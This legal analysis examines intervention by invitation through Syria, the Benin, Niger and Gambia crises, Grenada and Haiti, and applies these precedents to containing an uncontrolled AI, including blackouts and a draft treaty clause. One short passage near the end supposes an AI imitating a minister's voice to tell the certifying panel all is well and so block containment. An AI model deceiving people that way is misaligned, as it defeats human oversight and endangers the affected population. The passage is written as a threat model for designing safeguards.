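Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once led the Nusra Front, one of the groups Assad's government had asked foreign states to help it fight. He inherited two Russian bases, an air base at Hmeimim and a naval base at Tartous. Naharnet's *Syria says reached deal with Moscow on fate of Russian bases* (2026) calls them Russia's only official bases outside the former Soviet Union.

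Syria negotiated with Russia for 18 months rather than expel its forces, and announced a memorandum of understanding on 9 August 2026. Syria would take over the civilian facilities, including Hmeimim airport and a commercial berth at Tartous (Al-Monitor, *Syria and Russia reach deal on future of Tartous and Hmeimim bases*, 2026). The two bases would become joint training centres within three months. Russia had not confirmed the agreement on the day Syria announced it (Ben Ari, *Syria strikes deal to preserve Russia's military foothold on Mediterranean coast*, 2026). Oweis (2026), in *Syria and Russia save face with deal on military bases*, judged that Russia had kept its access while Damascus regained authority over closed parts of the coast.

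Russian troops stayed for more than a year and a half after the government that had invited them fell. The new authorities' willingness to negotiate while the troops remained looks like consent through conduct, but only to the troops' presence. Letting a foreign force keep its base during talks does not permit it to carry out air strikes. The memorandum also does not settle whether Assad's original invitation was valid, and the two sides could agree on the future of the bases without deciding that.

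Iran, which had also sent forces at Assad's request, withdrew most of them as he fell. The United States had fought ISIL in Syria for a decade without accepting an invitation from Damascus. In November 2025, al-Sharaa's government joined the US-led coalition against ISIL, and American forces could then work with a Syrian government whose consent Washington was willing to accept.

### Can a government authorise a foreign blackout?

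Gruetzemacher's containment measures go as far as switching off a region's electricity to stop an AI that nobody controls. A government might ask a foreign state to do this if it lacked the engineers or could no longer access its own grid. Lawyers worked out the limits on consent with air strikes and prisons in mind, so we can only infer how they apply to a blackout.

Horowitz and Hathaway's group both ask whether the government could lawfully do the same thing itself. Governments can usually order power cuts in an emergency. The main human rights treaties also let them suspend many rights, though not the right to life, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. A government could therefore probably authorise foreigners to cut a city's power for a few hours if residents were warned and hospitals had generators running. A blackout lasting weeks would be much harder to defend, because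 people would die without clean water, heating or medical care. It might still be lawful if the AI threatened to kill many more people and no milder measure would stop it, since a state also has a duty to protect its people from the AI.

The strict rule that Crootof applies to Ecuador forbids the authorities to kill someone deliberately unless that person poses an imminent threat. It does not fit a blackout well, because nobody intends the deaths that a blackout causes. But the foreign state could not easily avoid human rights law by calling the crisis a war. An AI with no people behind it is hardly an organised armed group, so the looser wartime rules on harm to civilians would probably not apply.

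The foreign state would also have to check what its host told it. Russia and Assad stretched the word "terrorist" to cover most of his armed opponents. A government could similarly claim that an AI had taken over a rebellious province's networks and ask a foreign state to disconnect them. If the government's real aim was to deprive the inhabitants of water and medicine, the request could be void on Peters's reasoning. If it had honestly overestimated the danger, the invitation would probably stand, and both states might be responsible for the harm. Technical evidence of the AI's presence would help distinguish a pretext from a mistake, but the AI could spread before anyone gathered it. Hathaway's group would forbid states from relying on consent only when it is manifestly unlawful, which might allow a foreign state to make a short, local cut first and investigate before extending it.

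A ministry cannot easily withdraw its consent once the foreign helpers have cut its communications. The two governments could therefore agree on a time limit, after which the engineers would have to restore service unless an official renewed the authorisation in person.

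## Benin, Niger and The Gambia: three presidents and consent given in advance by treaty

Three presidents in ECOWAS, the West African bloc, have sought outside help from different positions. Patrice Talon of Benin was still in office when he asked for help against a mutiny in December 2025. Mohamed Bazoum of Niger was being held by his own guards when he appealed for help in 2023. Adama Barrow of The Gambia had won an election but had never governed when he invited troops in 2017. ECOWAS members had agreed in a 1999 protocol that the bloc could intervene after a coup. A similar treaty might let foreign helpers act in an AI crisis when nobody in the government can ask them to.

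### Benin: a request answered within hours

On the morning of 7 December 2025, members of Benin's special forces seized the national television station in Cotonou, the country's biggest city. They also tried to detain Talon and took senior officers hostage, according to the Journal of Democracy. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, announced that Talon had been deposed.

Benin's foreign ministry sent Nigeria a note verbale, a formal diplomatic message, asking for immediate air support to protect the constitutional order, national institutions and the population. A second request asked for aircraft for surveillance and rapid intervention under Benin's coordination. It also asked for ground troops, "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority". The quotation comes from the Nigerian presidency's statement that day, *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria’s Armed Forces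 for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (State House, 2025).

Around midday Benin's interior minister said the coup had failed, and in the afternoon Talon said on television that the situation was under control. According to TheNigeriaLawyer's *ECOWAS deploys standby force to Benin following thwarted coup* (2025), the first reports of Nigerian air strikes came in the evening, as did an ECOWAS order to deploy its standby force. The aircraft had probably been in action for some time by then, because the Nigerian presidency said they had helped loyal troops clear the television station.

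The mutineers had regrouped at a military camp, according to The Star's *Tinubu hails his army for helping foil Benin coup* (2025). Benin's foreign minister, Olushegun Adjadi Bakari, later said the camp was in a crowded area, so the government had wanted a "surgical" strike on the armoured vehicles there. Speaking beside his Nigerian counterpart at the ECOWAS secretariat in Abuja, he also confirmed Nigeria's account of the requests, according to African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention*.

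This invitation is hard to fault. Talon held the office, and his ministry could still send a diplomatic note specifying what kind of help Benin wanted and who would command it. There is an older precedent from 1964, when mutinous soldiers took control of the capital of Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, and British troops restored order at the request of its elected president, Julius Nyerere. According to Wippman's *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, the operation attracted little comment at the UN.

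Talon's hold on office was stronger than his democratic record. African Business reports that new electoral rules had made it hard for opposition parties to take part, and that his supporters held most of the seats in parliament. After the mutiny, his government detained several opposition figures over alleged links to the plot, according to International IDEA (2025). If the right to invite troops depended mainly on democratic legitimacy, critics could have challenged his request. But he was plainly the president, and the mutineers had held a television station for a few hours.

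### Nigeria went in before ECOWAS decided

President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria said his forces had acted "within the ambit of the ECOWAS Protocol on Democracy and Good Governance". That 2001 protocol commits members to constitutional rule, but the rules on intervention are in the 1999 protocol, which gives the decision to a council of member states. Nigeria seems to have sent its aircraft before ECOWAS ordered anything.

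An opinion piece, TheCable's *Tinubu’s Benin Republic expedition*, objected that no ECOWAS standby force was in place and that the so-called ECOWAS force is often just Nigerian. It added that the UN Charter requires UN authorisation for regional enforcement, and that Nigeria's constitution requires the Senate's prior approval for combat abroad. The constitution makes an exception for imminent danger, but the president must then seek the Senate's consent within seven days. Tinubu wrote to the Senate, citing an urgent appeal from Talon, according to allAfrica's *Coup*. Lawmakers approved the deployment on 9 December, two days after it began.

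These objections do not affect Benin's consent. A state may accept a neighbour's invitation without asking a regional body first, and the Charter's rule on regional enforcement does not bar help that the host has validly requested. Nigeria's constitution protects Nigerians against a president who goes to war alone, so a breach of it would not wrong Benin. Another opinion piece, TheCable's *Benin coup*, defended the operation as an ordinary intervention by invitation.

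The lack of a collective decision would have mattered much more if Talon's request had been doubtful, because Nigeria would then have had to rely on the 1999 protocol, which does not let one member intervene on its own initiative. Other ECOWAS countries later sent troops to join the Nigerians, but the operation already had a legal basis.

### Niger: an appeal from captivity

On 26 July 2023 guards under General Abdourahamane Tchiani stopped Bazoum from leaving his residence. France had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger. According to *La crise du Niger et les perspectives d’intervention militaire* (Corten, 2023), within hours Niger's foreign minister and the commander of its national guard reportedly asked France to intervene, but Bazoum opposed this because he preferred to negotiate. Around midnight a group of officers announced on television that his government was over. Two days later Tchiani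 declared himself president.

ECOWAS gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum or face possible military action. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war. On 3 August Bazoum published an article in *The Washington Post* calling on the United States and "the entire international community to help us restore our constitutional order". A week later ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy, but the force never entered Niger.

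Lawyers disagree about whether the article was an invitation. Corten says consent to military action must be specific, and he contrasts Bazoum's general appeal with President Hadi's explicit request for military intervention in Yemen. He adds that Bazoum had turned down French help and later took his case to the ECOWAS court, which suggests he preferred diplomacy. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, accept that the article did not ask for force but say it might be read as an implicit request. They compare it with the border protocol in which the International Court of Justice found Congo's consent to Ugandan troops. The comparison is weak because the Ugandan troops were already in Congo by agreement, whereas ECOWAS had no force in Niger.

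They also disagree about whether Bazoum still had the authority to invite anyone. Buchan and Tsagourias think he did, because he had been elected and the UN Security Council's press statement of 28 July called his administration the legitimate government. Corten thinks Bazoum did not, because he no longer controlled anything. Corten takes the African Union and ECOWAS sanctions on the state of Niger as evidence that both organizations accepted the junta as its representative. By October the junta's appointee also represented Niger at the UN.

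Sierra Leone is a disputed precedent. Buchan and Tsagourias count President Kabbah's return in 1998 as an intervention at the invitation of a deposed president. Corten replies that the ECOWAS troops who restored him were already in the country by agreement and had come under attack, so they had another justification.

ECOWAS's failure to act in Niger is poor evidence of what it thought the law allowed. Nigerian lawmakers refused to let Tinubu send troops, according to TheCable. Obasi says in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that divisions at home and in the region defeated Tinubu's efforts. The threat of a wider war would have given governments a reason to hold back even if Bazoum had made a legally flawless request.

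In an AI crisis, as in the reported exchange with France, a foreign government may struggle to tell whether a president is refusing help freely. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that if an authorised official asks for help and the president refuses it, the refusal prevails because the president is the highest authority, unless captors forced the president to refuse. Bazoum was already surrounded by hostile guards when he reportedly refused French help. He may have been sincere, but French officials would have found it hard to be sure.

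### The Gambia: an invitation from a newcomer

Yahya Jammeh, The Gambia's long-serving ruler, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Barrow. He conceded, then changed his mind and tried to stay in office. On 17 December, ECOWAS announced that it would take all necessary measures to enforce the result.

Barrow took the oath of office in Dakar, Senegal, on 19 January 2017 and appealed to ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for support the same day. Within hours, about 7,000 ECOWAS troops, most of them Senegalese, entered The Gambia. They paused their advance, and Jammeh gave up power. Niyo (2025) observes in *More Stick and Less Carrot* that the operation's legality depended on Barrow's consent, although he had little effective control at the time.

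The Security Council also adopted Resolution 2337 that day. The resolution recognised Barrow's election and urged a political solution but did not authorise force. According to Corten, ECOWAS had wanted authorisation. He thinks the Council chose instead to treat Barrow as someone entitled to ask a regional organisation for help, as it had with Hadi.

Corten sees this as the main difference from Niger, where the Council adopted no resolution. The form of the Council's support cannot fully explain the difference, since France entered Mali in 2013 with only a press statement behind it. But Mali's interim president still held the capital. When an inviter controls nothing, other governments seem to want a clearer endorsement, and Barrow had one. He was also safe in Dakar and could speak freely, while Bazoum was held by the people an intervention would have attacked.

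The Gambian case does not show that every elected leader may call in a foreign army. Niyo cites the lawyers Claus Kreß and Benjamin Nußberger, who warn that the case gives no general permission to use force in support of democracy.

### Consent written into a treaty

Article 25 of ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping* (1999) lists the situations in which the bloc may act. One is the "overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government". Others include aggression, massive human rights violations, and internal conflicts that threaten regional peace or risk causing a humanitarian disaster. The bloc's Mediation and Security Council may also add any other situation.

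That council has nine member states and can authorise every form of intervention, from mediation to troops. Six members make a quorum and two-thirds of those present can decide, so four governments could in principle decide to send soldiers into another member state. A member can ask the bloc to act, as Benin could have done, but the protocol does not require the host's agreement. *Writing the Script* (Hartmann and Striebinger, 2015) describes the council as able to decide on interventions "against the will of target countries".

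The African Union has a similar power. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act of 2000 lets it intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene. As of August 2022 the Union had never used this power, according to Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities*. An amendment would add a further ground for intervention, a serious threat to "legitimate order". Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the amended text to argue that the Union could have acted in Niger, but Svicevic noted that the amendment was not yet in force when he wrote.

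Powerful states long used such clauses to dominate weaker ones, the German lawyer Svenja Raube writes in Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger*. Turkey cited the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. For its 2019 offensive in northern Syria, it cited a 1998 agreement that let it take security measures within five kilometres of the border. Not every such clause is sinister. A 2002 treaty lets France intervene in Monaco in certain cases without a fresh invitation, according to Kiel's 2024 review of Raube's book on the subject, *Die antizipierte Einladung zur militärischen Gewaltanwendung im Völkerrecht*.

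Both African provisions would be hard to use in an AI crisis. A loss of control is not in itself a coup or a crime against humanity, so ECOWAS would probably have to rely on its power to add other situations. Buchan and Tsagourias defend the protocol's general wording by arguing that it names the circumstances in which the bloc may intervene. That defence does not cover a circumstance that the council names only after the crisis has begun. Article 45 of the protocol deals with a government whose authority is "absent", but it provides only for support in restoring political authority, for example by organising elections.

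### Does someone have to confirm the consent?

Erika de Wet, a professor of international law at Graz, calls such provisions "pro-invasion" clauses. In a passage that Buchan and Tsagourias quote, she argues that consent under them "must be complemented by ad hoc consent at the time of the forcible measures". In her view, the host's government must still agree to the operation itself, even if a treaty already provides for intervention. The Institut de droit international took a similar position in its 2011 resolution on military assistance.

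De Wet's main evidence is African practice, which she thinks reflects a state's right to withdraw its consent at any time. ECOWAS entered The Gambia only after Barrow asked it to. In December 2015 the African Union threatened to send a force to Burundi, whose president had taken a disputed third term, with or without the government's consent. The government refused, and the Union backed down.

Supporters of this view also rely on the ban on force, which Corten, like Dinstein, treats as a peremptory norm that no treaty can override. He thinks that troops are not acting against the host if it consents at the time, but that they are using force against it if its government opposes them when they arrive, even if the state consented in an earlier treaty. He also argues that ECOWAS would need the Security Council's authorisation, because the UN Charter requires it for regional enforcement and prevails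 over other treaties.

Buchan and Tsagourias reject all of this. They argue that a treaty binds the state and not just the government that signed it, so it survives a change of government. A state that regrets its commitment can leave by the agreed procedure, which takes a year under the ECOWAS protocol. They also argue that states exercise their sovereignty when they accept such limits, and that a treaty creating an organisation with its own powers deserves particular respect.

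They see no reason why the ban on force should allow military action when a government consents at the time but not when the state has consented in advance by treaty. Either form of consent covers the same action and takes it outside the ban. They conclude that such action is not enforcement against the host, so ECOWAS does not need the Security Council's authorisation. The 1999 protocol requires it only to inform the UN. They also deny that the ban is a peremptory norm, which is a much less common position, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

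Their most persuasive argument is that a government which has seized power illegally or is massacring its people will hardly invite foreign troops to stop it. If ECOWAS always needed that government's agreement, its power to intervene without the host's approval would be useless in the cases for which members created it. De Wet's supporters could answer that the clause would still help an elected president in exile, who could confirm the consent and use a procedure already in place. The clause would then have some purpose, but a much narrower one than its wording suggests.

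The practice does not clearly support either side. Buchan and Tsagourias say the African Union dropped its plan to intervene in Burundi because members doubted that the situation was grave enough, while Corten thinks it accepted that it needed Security Council authorization. ECOWAS had a request available in both The Gambia and Benin, so it did not need to test whether the treaty alone was enough.

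Raube takes a position between the two. She holds that treaty consent is a sufficient legal basis unless the state revokes it, which it may do at any time, whatever the treaty says about notice. Only someone who could validly invite troops can revoke that consent, so it remained in force if Bazoum was still Niger's president, but the junta's protests had revoked it if the junta had become the government. Like Lieblich, Raube raises the possibility that a junta should be unable to revoke consent immediately after a coup, and Niyo favours at least a temporary restriction.

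Raube reads a paragraph of the International Court of Justice's judgment on Uganda's troops in Congo as allowing a state to revoke its consent at any time. Buchan and Tsagourias infer from the same paragraph that, because informal consent can end informally, consent given in a treaty must end by the treaty's own procedure. The court did not have to decide how treaty consent ends, because the arrangement before it was informal. Raube's reading fits better with the view, discussed in connection with Mali, that foreign troops need the host's continuing consent.

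### When nobody can answer

Everyone in this debate has mainly considered governments that could still say yes or no. An AI crisis might leave no one able to do so. De Wet's rule, applied strictly, would then make the treaty useless, because a neighbouring state would have to wait for a confirmation that nobody could give.

Her reasons for the rule are weaker here. A right to withdraw consent protects a state that has changed its mind, and nothing suggests this state has. Corten's concern about force against a state is also strongest when the state's government objects. The neighbour would not be relying on presumed consent, which the International Law Commission rejects, because the state actually consented when it joined the treaty. The remaining difficulty is that it did so years earlier and may not have foreseen this crisis.

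Buchan and Tsagourias's rule would let the operation go ahead. But if ending the consent required a year's notice, a government that regained its communications on the third day could not legally make the foreigners leave. Few states would sign a treaty on those terms when the foreigners might be inside their tax and health systems.

Raube's approach suits an AI crisis best. The treaty would provide the state's consent while its government could not communicate, and the government could end the operation as soon as it could communicate again. The advance invitation would be very useful in that interval because nobody could make a new decision or revoke the old one, although Kiel remarks that an invitation the host can override or revoke at any time might seem to have little use.

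Advance consent by treaty is still an untested basis for sending troops. In 1996, Wippman listed whether a state can bind itself in advance among the open questions, and it remained open after all three ECOWAS crises. A treaty limited to engineers and technical measures would be legally safer. Many of the objections to advance consent come from the special status of the ban on force, and foreign specialists who isolate a server are not normally using force. States already agree in advance to many official acts by foreigners on their territory, so consent to technical help would be less novel.

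### A clause for loss of control

The table compares the 1999 protocol with a possible clause for an AI crisis. The clause is an original sketch, not a published proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Question | ECOWAS protocol | Sketch of an AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A listed event such as a coup, or any other situation the council chooses | People can no longer constrain an AI system operating in the state, and none of the officials on an agreed list can be reached for six hours |
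| Who certifies this? | The nine-member council, by two-thirds of those present | A standing panel of engineers and diplomats from five states, none of which may send the help |
| What is permitted? | Anything from mediation to military intervention | Examining and disconnecting sites on a list drawn up by the host, and cutting power to those sites alone |
| For how long? | No fixed limit, but the council reviews mandates | 72 hours, renewable once by a vote of all the treaty's members |
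| Who can stop it? | The council, or the state by leaving the treaty after a year's notice | Any official on the host's list |

The trigger needs both a dangerous AI and a government that has gone silent. If a dangerous AI were enough, foreigners could enter while a capable government was dealing with the problem itself. Silence alone would be just as bad a test, since a storm or a damaged cable can cut off a small country. A hostile neighbour could also cause the silence on purpose, so the states that certify the emergency should not be the ones that send the engineers.

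Wippman's reasons for trusting regional organisations support a panel with members from several countries. States with different interests have to agree, which makes it harder for one of them to act purely for its own benefit, and neighbours usually understand local conditions better than distant powers. But he warns that a regional body can be a cover for its strongest member. The panel's membership should therefore rotate, and a large state should not be able to appoint its clients.

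A full vote might take too long. ECOWAS gave its order on the day of the Benin mutiny, which is quick for an international organisation, but Nigerian aircraft had apparently arrived before the order. An AI could spread much further than a mutiny in the same number of hours. Under the sketch, the small panel can start the operation and the members then decide whether it should continue.

The list of sites serves the same purpose as the requirement in Benin's second note that Beninese commanders approve missions. A government that cannot respond cannot approve each step, so it has to make those choices beforehand. It might list commercial data centres and leave out hospitals, military networks and the national grid. However, the engineers could not follow the AI to a site that nobody had thought to include. Blacking out a region would need separate authority, and so would posting armed guards,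 whose presence would revive the dispute over force.

The rule for stopping the operation is the hardest to write. In Raube's view the treaty cannot require one procedure, but it could set out what the engineers must do while they check an order to stop. They might be required to take no new measures, leave the disconnected sites as they are, and meet an official on the list in person within a few hours. A forger would then have little chance of getting the data centres reconnected, and a real minister would not have to wait long.

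An AI that had read the treaty and could imitate a minister's voice might also answer the panel's calls, say that everything was under control, and keep the clause from taking effect. The panel should therefore require a reply in person, perhaps to diplomats already in the capital, who could walk to the ministry.

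## Grenada in 1983 and Haiti from 2021: inviting help when no government functions

Few states have consented to intervention in advance by treaty, so when a state's institutions stop working, somebody usually has to ask for help at the time. The Governor-General, a largely ceremonial head of state, made the request in Grenada in 1983, and an unelected prime minister made it in Haiti in 2022. Foreign troops went to both countries. The UN General Assembly deplored the intervention in Grenada, while the Security Council authorised the one in Haiti.

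### Grenada: a dead prime minister and a military council

Maurice Bishop, a Marxist-Leninist, had governed the Caribbean island of Grenada since a coup in 1979. On 19 October 1983, during a power struggle in his party, soldiers killed him and several colleagues. A Revolutionary Military Council took over and imposed a curfew. Six days later the United States invaded, with small contingents from neighbouring countries.

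According to the legal analysis *The Grenada Intervention*, President Ronald Reagan had three reasons for taking part. The Governor-General, Sir Paul Scoon, had appealed through a confidential channel for help in restoring order. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a bloc of seven small states including Grenada, had decided that the crisis threatened the region and requested help under its defence treaty. Reagan also wanted to protect the approximately 1,000 Americans on the island.

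The danger to Americans could at most have justified an evacuation. The OECS treaty covered defence against external aggression and required unanimous decisions, but nobody represented Grenada when the other members decided to act. If anything could justify removing the military council, it was therefore Scoon's request.

### When did Scoon ask?

Other Caribbean governments asked for help before Scoon did. On 21 October the OECS, joined by Barbados and Jamaica, invited the United States to "depose the outlaw regime in Grenada by any means", according to the British Academy's *The Grenada intervention*. Reagan's report to Congress on the day of the landings, listed in a war powers database as *Report 19831025A*, described the aim as joining the OECS forces and did not mention Scoon. American officials made his appeal public only once he was safe.

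A British diplomat visited Scoon the weekend before the invasion. The British Foreign Secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that Scoon had not asked the diplomat for military intervention, directly or indirectly. Scoon maintained in his memoirs that he had orally asked the diplomat to pass on such a request. He told the BBC on 31 October 1983 that he had wanted outside help but not an invasion. A written request is dated 24 October, but by several accounts Scoon signed it only after American troops had reached him. A British parliamentary committee investigated in 1984 and could not establish when he had asked or for what.

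The landings could be lawful only if Scoon consented before they began. If he asked for help orally on 23 October, the request was early enough, even though the Americans were already planning to invade. If he first asked by signing the letter, his consent could cover only the troops' presence from then on. There was good reason to keep the request secret, since the military council could have harmed him, but the secrecy left other governments relying on the word of the states that had invaded.

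The content of the request is also uncertain. A request for help restoring order may not amount to consent to an invasion by a superpower.

### The argument from reserve powers

Scoon, the Governor-General, represented Queen Elizabeth II, Grenada's head of state. Under the 1973 constitution he exercised her executive authority, but normally only on ministers' advice. Bishop's government suspended the constitution but kept the office of Governor-General. Caribbean ministers who met after the 1979 coup wanted a return to constitutional rule and considered it important that the Governor-General remained in place, according to *Non-Intervention and Intervention*.

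Scoon's supporters argued that the powers of this residual office grew in an emergency. Governors-general have reserve powers, which they can use without ministerial advice, for instance to appoint a prime minister when nobody holds the post. Scoon's supporters reasoned that, with Bishop dead and no lawful cabinet to advise him, Scoon was the only constitutional authority left and could do what was necessary to save the state. His British legal adviser described to the New Statesman a chain of authority with the Queen at the top and Scoon directly below her.

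One objection is that reserve powers exist to produce a government, and inviting a foreign army goes far beyond that. Some politicians in London also argued that Scoon should have consulted the Queen or the government in place. The case for consulting the government is weak, because that meant the military council, which the intervention was supposed to overthrow. But he could have tried to reach the Queen through the British diplomat, and nothing suggests that he did.

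Scoon also had no control over the island. The military council did, though it had ruled for only six days, under a curfew, and was hardly an established government. After the invasion Scoon appointed an interim administration, and Grenada held elections in December 1984. This showed that people would accept his authority, but American troops were protecting it by then.

The Governor-General's claim to speak for Grenada was respectable, and stronger than any private citizen's. It could plausibly support a request for help in restoring order until Grenadians could form a government. It is harder to see how an official with a largely ceremonial role could authorise an invasion on his own.

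### How other states voted

Guyana introduced a draft resolution in the Security Council condemning the invasion and demanding that foreign forces leave. Stabroek News' *The conquest of Grenada in 1983* recounts that eleven members voted for it, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. Britain abstained. On 2 November the General Assembly adopted a similar text that deplored the intervention as a flagrant violation of international law. The vote was 108 to 9, with 27 abstentions, and most of the nine votes against came from states that had taken part in the intervention.

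The Assembly's vote shows that Scoon's request persuaded few governments outside the coalition, although the Assembly did not rule on his powers and some governments would have condemned an American invasion of a left-wing state no matter who had asked for it. Unlike Hadi in Yemen, Scoon had no Security Council endorsement before the troops arrived.

### Haiti: a disputed prime minister asks for troops

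Gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse of Haiti on 7 July 2021. The line of succession had already largely broken down. The head of the supreme court had died in June, and parliament had not functioned since January 2020 because the country had not held elections. Two men claimed to be prime minister. Moïse had named one of them, Ariel Henry, two days before his death, but Henry had not been sworn in. Henry took office on 20 July, after a group of foreign ambassadors backed him.

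On 7 October 2022 Henry's cabinet authorised him to request a specialised armed force from abroad. Gangs were blocking the country's main fuel terminal, and cholera had returned. His opponents, including a broad coalition of parties and civic groups, objected that he had no mandate from voters or parliament and could not commit the country to a foreign deployment. They had a reasonable argument under Haitian law, but they had no government of their own that could refuse the troops. Henry also had his ministers' support, which Scoon did not, and Haiti's diplomats spoke for him at the UN.

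Haitian police regained control of the fuel terminal in November 2022, long before any foreign force arrived. The gangs went on gaining ground elsewhere.

### The Kenyan-led mission

The Security Council took almost a year to act. On 2 October 2023 it adopted Resolution 2699 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised a Multinational Security Support mission to help the Haitian police. Kenya would lead the mission and volunteer states would supply the personnel, so it was not a UN peacekeeping force.

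Kenya's High Court then blocked the deployment, partly because Kenya had no reciprocal agreement with Haiti. Henry flew to Nairobi and signed one on 1 March 2024. While he was abroad, the gangs launched a coordinated attack on the capital, Port-au-Prince, and he could not return. He announced on 11 March that he would step down, and a nine-member transitional presidential council replaced him in April.

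The first 400 Kenyan officers landed on 25 June 2024, more than 20 months after Henry's request and two months after he left office. If the mission had depended only on his consent, Kenya would have had to ask whether the new council still wanted it. The council did, but Resolution 2699 would have remained in force even if it had not.

### The Gang Suppression Force

The transitional council was supposed to hand power to elected officials by 7 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *10022nd Meeting (PM)* (2025). CSIS's *The United States Votes to Establish a Haiti Gang Suppression Force* reports that disputes among the council's members kept it from developing a coherent strategy on security, the constitution or elections. In October 2025 the council suspended its review of the constitution, according to a United Nations report (2026). Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, the prime minister the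 council had appointed, continued to govern after the deadline.

The Kenyan-led mission never reached its planned strength of 2,500. On 30 September 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2793, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution turned the mission into a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people. The earlier mission had concentrated on supporting and training the police. The new force could fight gangs independently, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

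The first Chadian officers arrived on 1 April 2026, six months after the resolution (PassBlue's *The New UN-Backed Anti-Gang Force Is Finally Arriving in Haiti* (2026)). In July the force and the Haitian government signed an agreement on its legal status. In September the Council extended the mandate until 31 March 2027, with the same three states abstaining (Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026)). They objected that the response dealt only with security (Europa Press' *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra las pandillas* (2026)). By mid-October the force had 1,563 people, less than a third of its ceiling.

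### El Salvador sends its own troops

On 18 October 2026 gang members in Port-au-Prince ambushed an armoured vehicle and abducted four Salvadoran aviation technicians serving with the force. Within four days El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, sent 100 special forces soldiers to look for them, according to ABC News' *El Salvador deploys special forces to Haiti* (2026). By 27 October about 1,000 Salvadoran troops had arrived, an official in Haiti said in AsiaOne's *El Salvador rushes some 1,000 troops to Haiti after gang ambush* (2026).

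Bukele and Fils-Aimé discussed the deployment by phone on 28 October, and El Salvador then announced that it would send more than 2,000 troops in total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *El Salvador’s Troops Are Fighting Haiti’s Gangs. Who Is Protecting Civilians?* (2026) points out that this was more soldiers in two weeks than the UN-backed force had gathered in a year.

Haiti's statement placed its cooperation with El Salvador within the framework of the Gang Suppression Force, "particularly to support search operations and address security challenges". El Salvador's statement did not mention the force, and neither statement referred to an agreement on the troops' legal status, according to Muth (2026) in *El Salvador sends 2000 troops to Haiti*. On 3 November a UN spokesman said that about 200 Salvadorans came under the force's mandate, while the Associated Press counted at least 2,500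 in the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Says About 200 Salvadoran Personnel in Haiti Fall Under GSF Mandate* (2026).

Most of these soldiers therefore needed Haiti's consent, and the evidence for it is patchy. Muth cites a report by the news site Axios that Haiti's government had agreed to the escalation, but the agreement's date and terms are unknown. Haiti's council of ministers did not approve a "cooperation agreement" until 17 November, according to Jamaica Observer's *Haiti formalizes security agreement with El Salvador following troop deployment* (2026). That was nearly four weeks after the special forces arrived.

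In 24 Horas' *La mano dura de Bukele llega a Haití entre controversias legales* (2026), Romain Le Cour Grandmaison, who studies organised crime in Haiti, said the first troops had arrived before El Salvador and Haiti signed anything, and that outsiders did not know who commanded them, what rules they fought under or how long they would stay. In the same article, Günther Maihold, a political scientist in Berlin, feared that the two states were constructing a legal justification after the fact. Lindstrom and Cooper (2026), in *Bukele's Troops in Haiti*, argued that the deployment entrenched a security model outside legal constraints and UN safeguards.

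The lack of a signed agreement does not by itself make the deployment unlawful, because a state can consent informally. Haitian officials let the aircraft land, and on 26 November the heads of the army and police visited the Salvadoran base to thank the troops, according to Acento's *Las tropas salvadoreñas seguirán en Haití hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). It would be hard to argue that Haiti's government objected.

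It is less clear what the government agreed to. If it had accepted only troops working within the UN-backed force, those operating outside that force exceeded Haiti's consent, at least until ministers approved the agreement. A search for four missing men also differs from a campaign against the gangs that control much of the capital. The two governments could remove much of this doubt by publishing the agreement, as Amnesty International has urged.

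The confusion was also dangerous. On 31 October, stray bullets from a fight between Salvadoran soldiers and gangs hit the US embassy. A few days later, the senior American diplomat in Haiti told Fils-Aimé that Salvadoran helicopters had nearly killed Chadian members of the UN-backed force. El Salvador denied this.

| Force in Haiti | Main legal basis | Planned | Delivered | First arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
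| Kenyan-led mission | Henry's request and Resolution 2699 | 2,500 | About 1,000 | 20 months after the request |
| Gang Suppression Force | Resolution 2793 | Up to 5,550 | 1,563 by mid-October 2026 | Six months after the resolution |
| Salvadoran deployment | Agreement with Haiti, text unpublished | More than 2,000 | At least 2,500 by early November 2026, including about 200 in the UN-backed force | Within four days of the ambush |

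### Why authorisation mattered more as the government weakened

In 2022 Haiti had a cabinet that could make a formal request, although its leader was unelected. By 2024 he was stranded abroad, and a divided council replaced him. The council's mandate had run out by February 2026. Over the same period, the Security Council expanded the powers of foreign forces from helping the police to fighting gangs on their own. An invitation from Haiti therefore became a less secure basis for the operation, even though these wider powers called for a more secure one.

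Authorisation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter solves this problem because it does not depend on the host's consent. A contributing state does not have to decide who governs Haiti or worry that the next prime minister will deny that the last one had authority. The Security Council can also set the tasks, duration and reporting rules, which a weak host may be unable to negotiate with a stronger state. El Salvador's agreement with Haiti may contain such terms, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

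One could argue instead that Henry's consent was valid all along, and that the Council acted because Kenya wanted political cover and the mission needed support from other states. The Council did not say that Henry's request was insufficient. The same doubt arose over ECOWAS's request for a resolution on Mali. The Council's practice in Haiti is better evidence of what made states willing to send forces than of what the law required.

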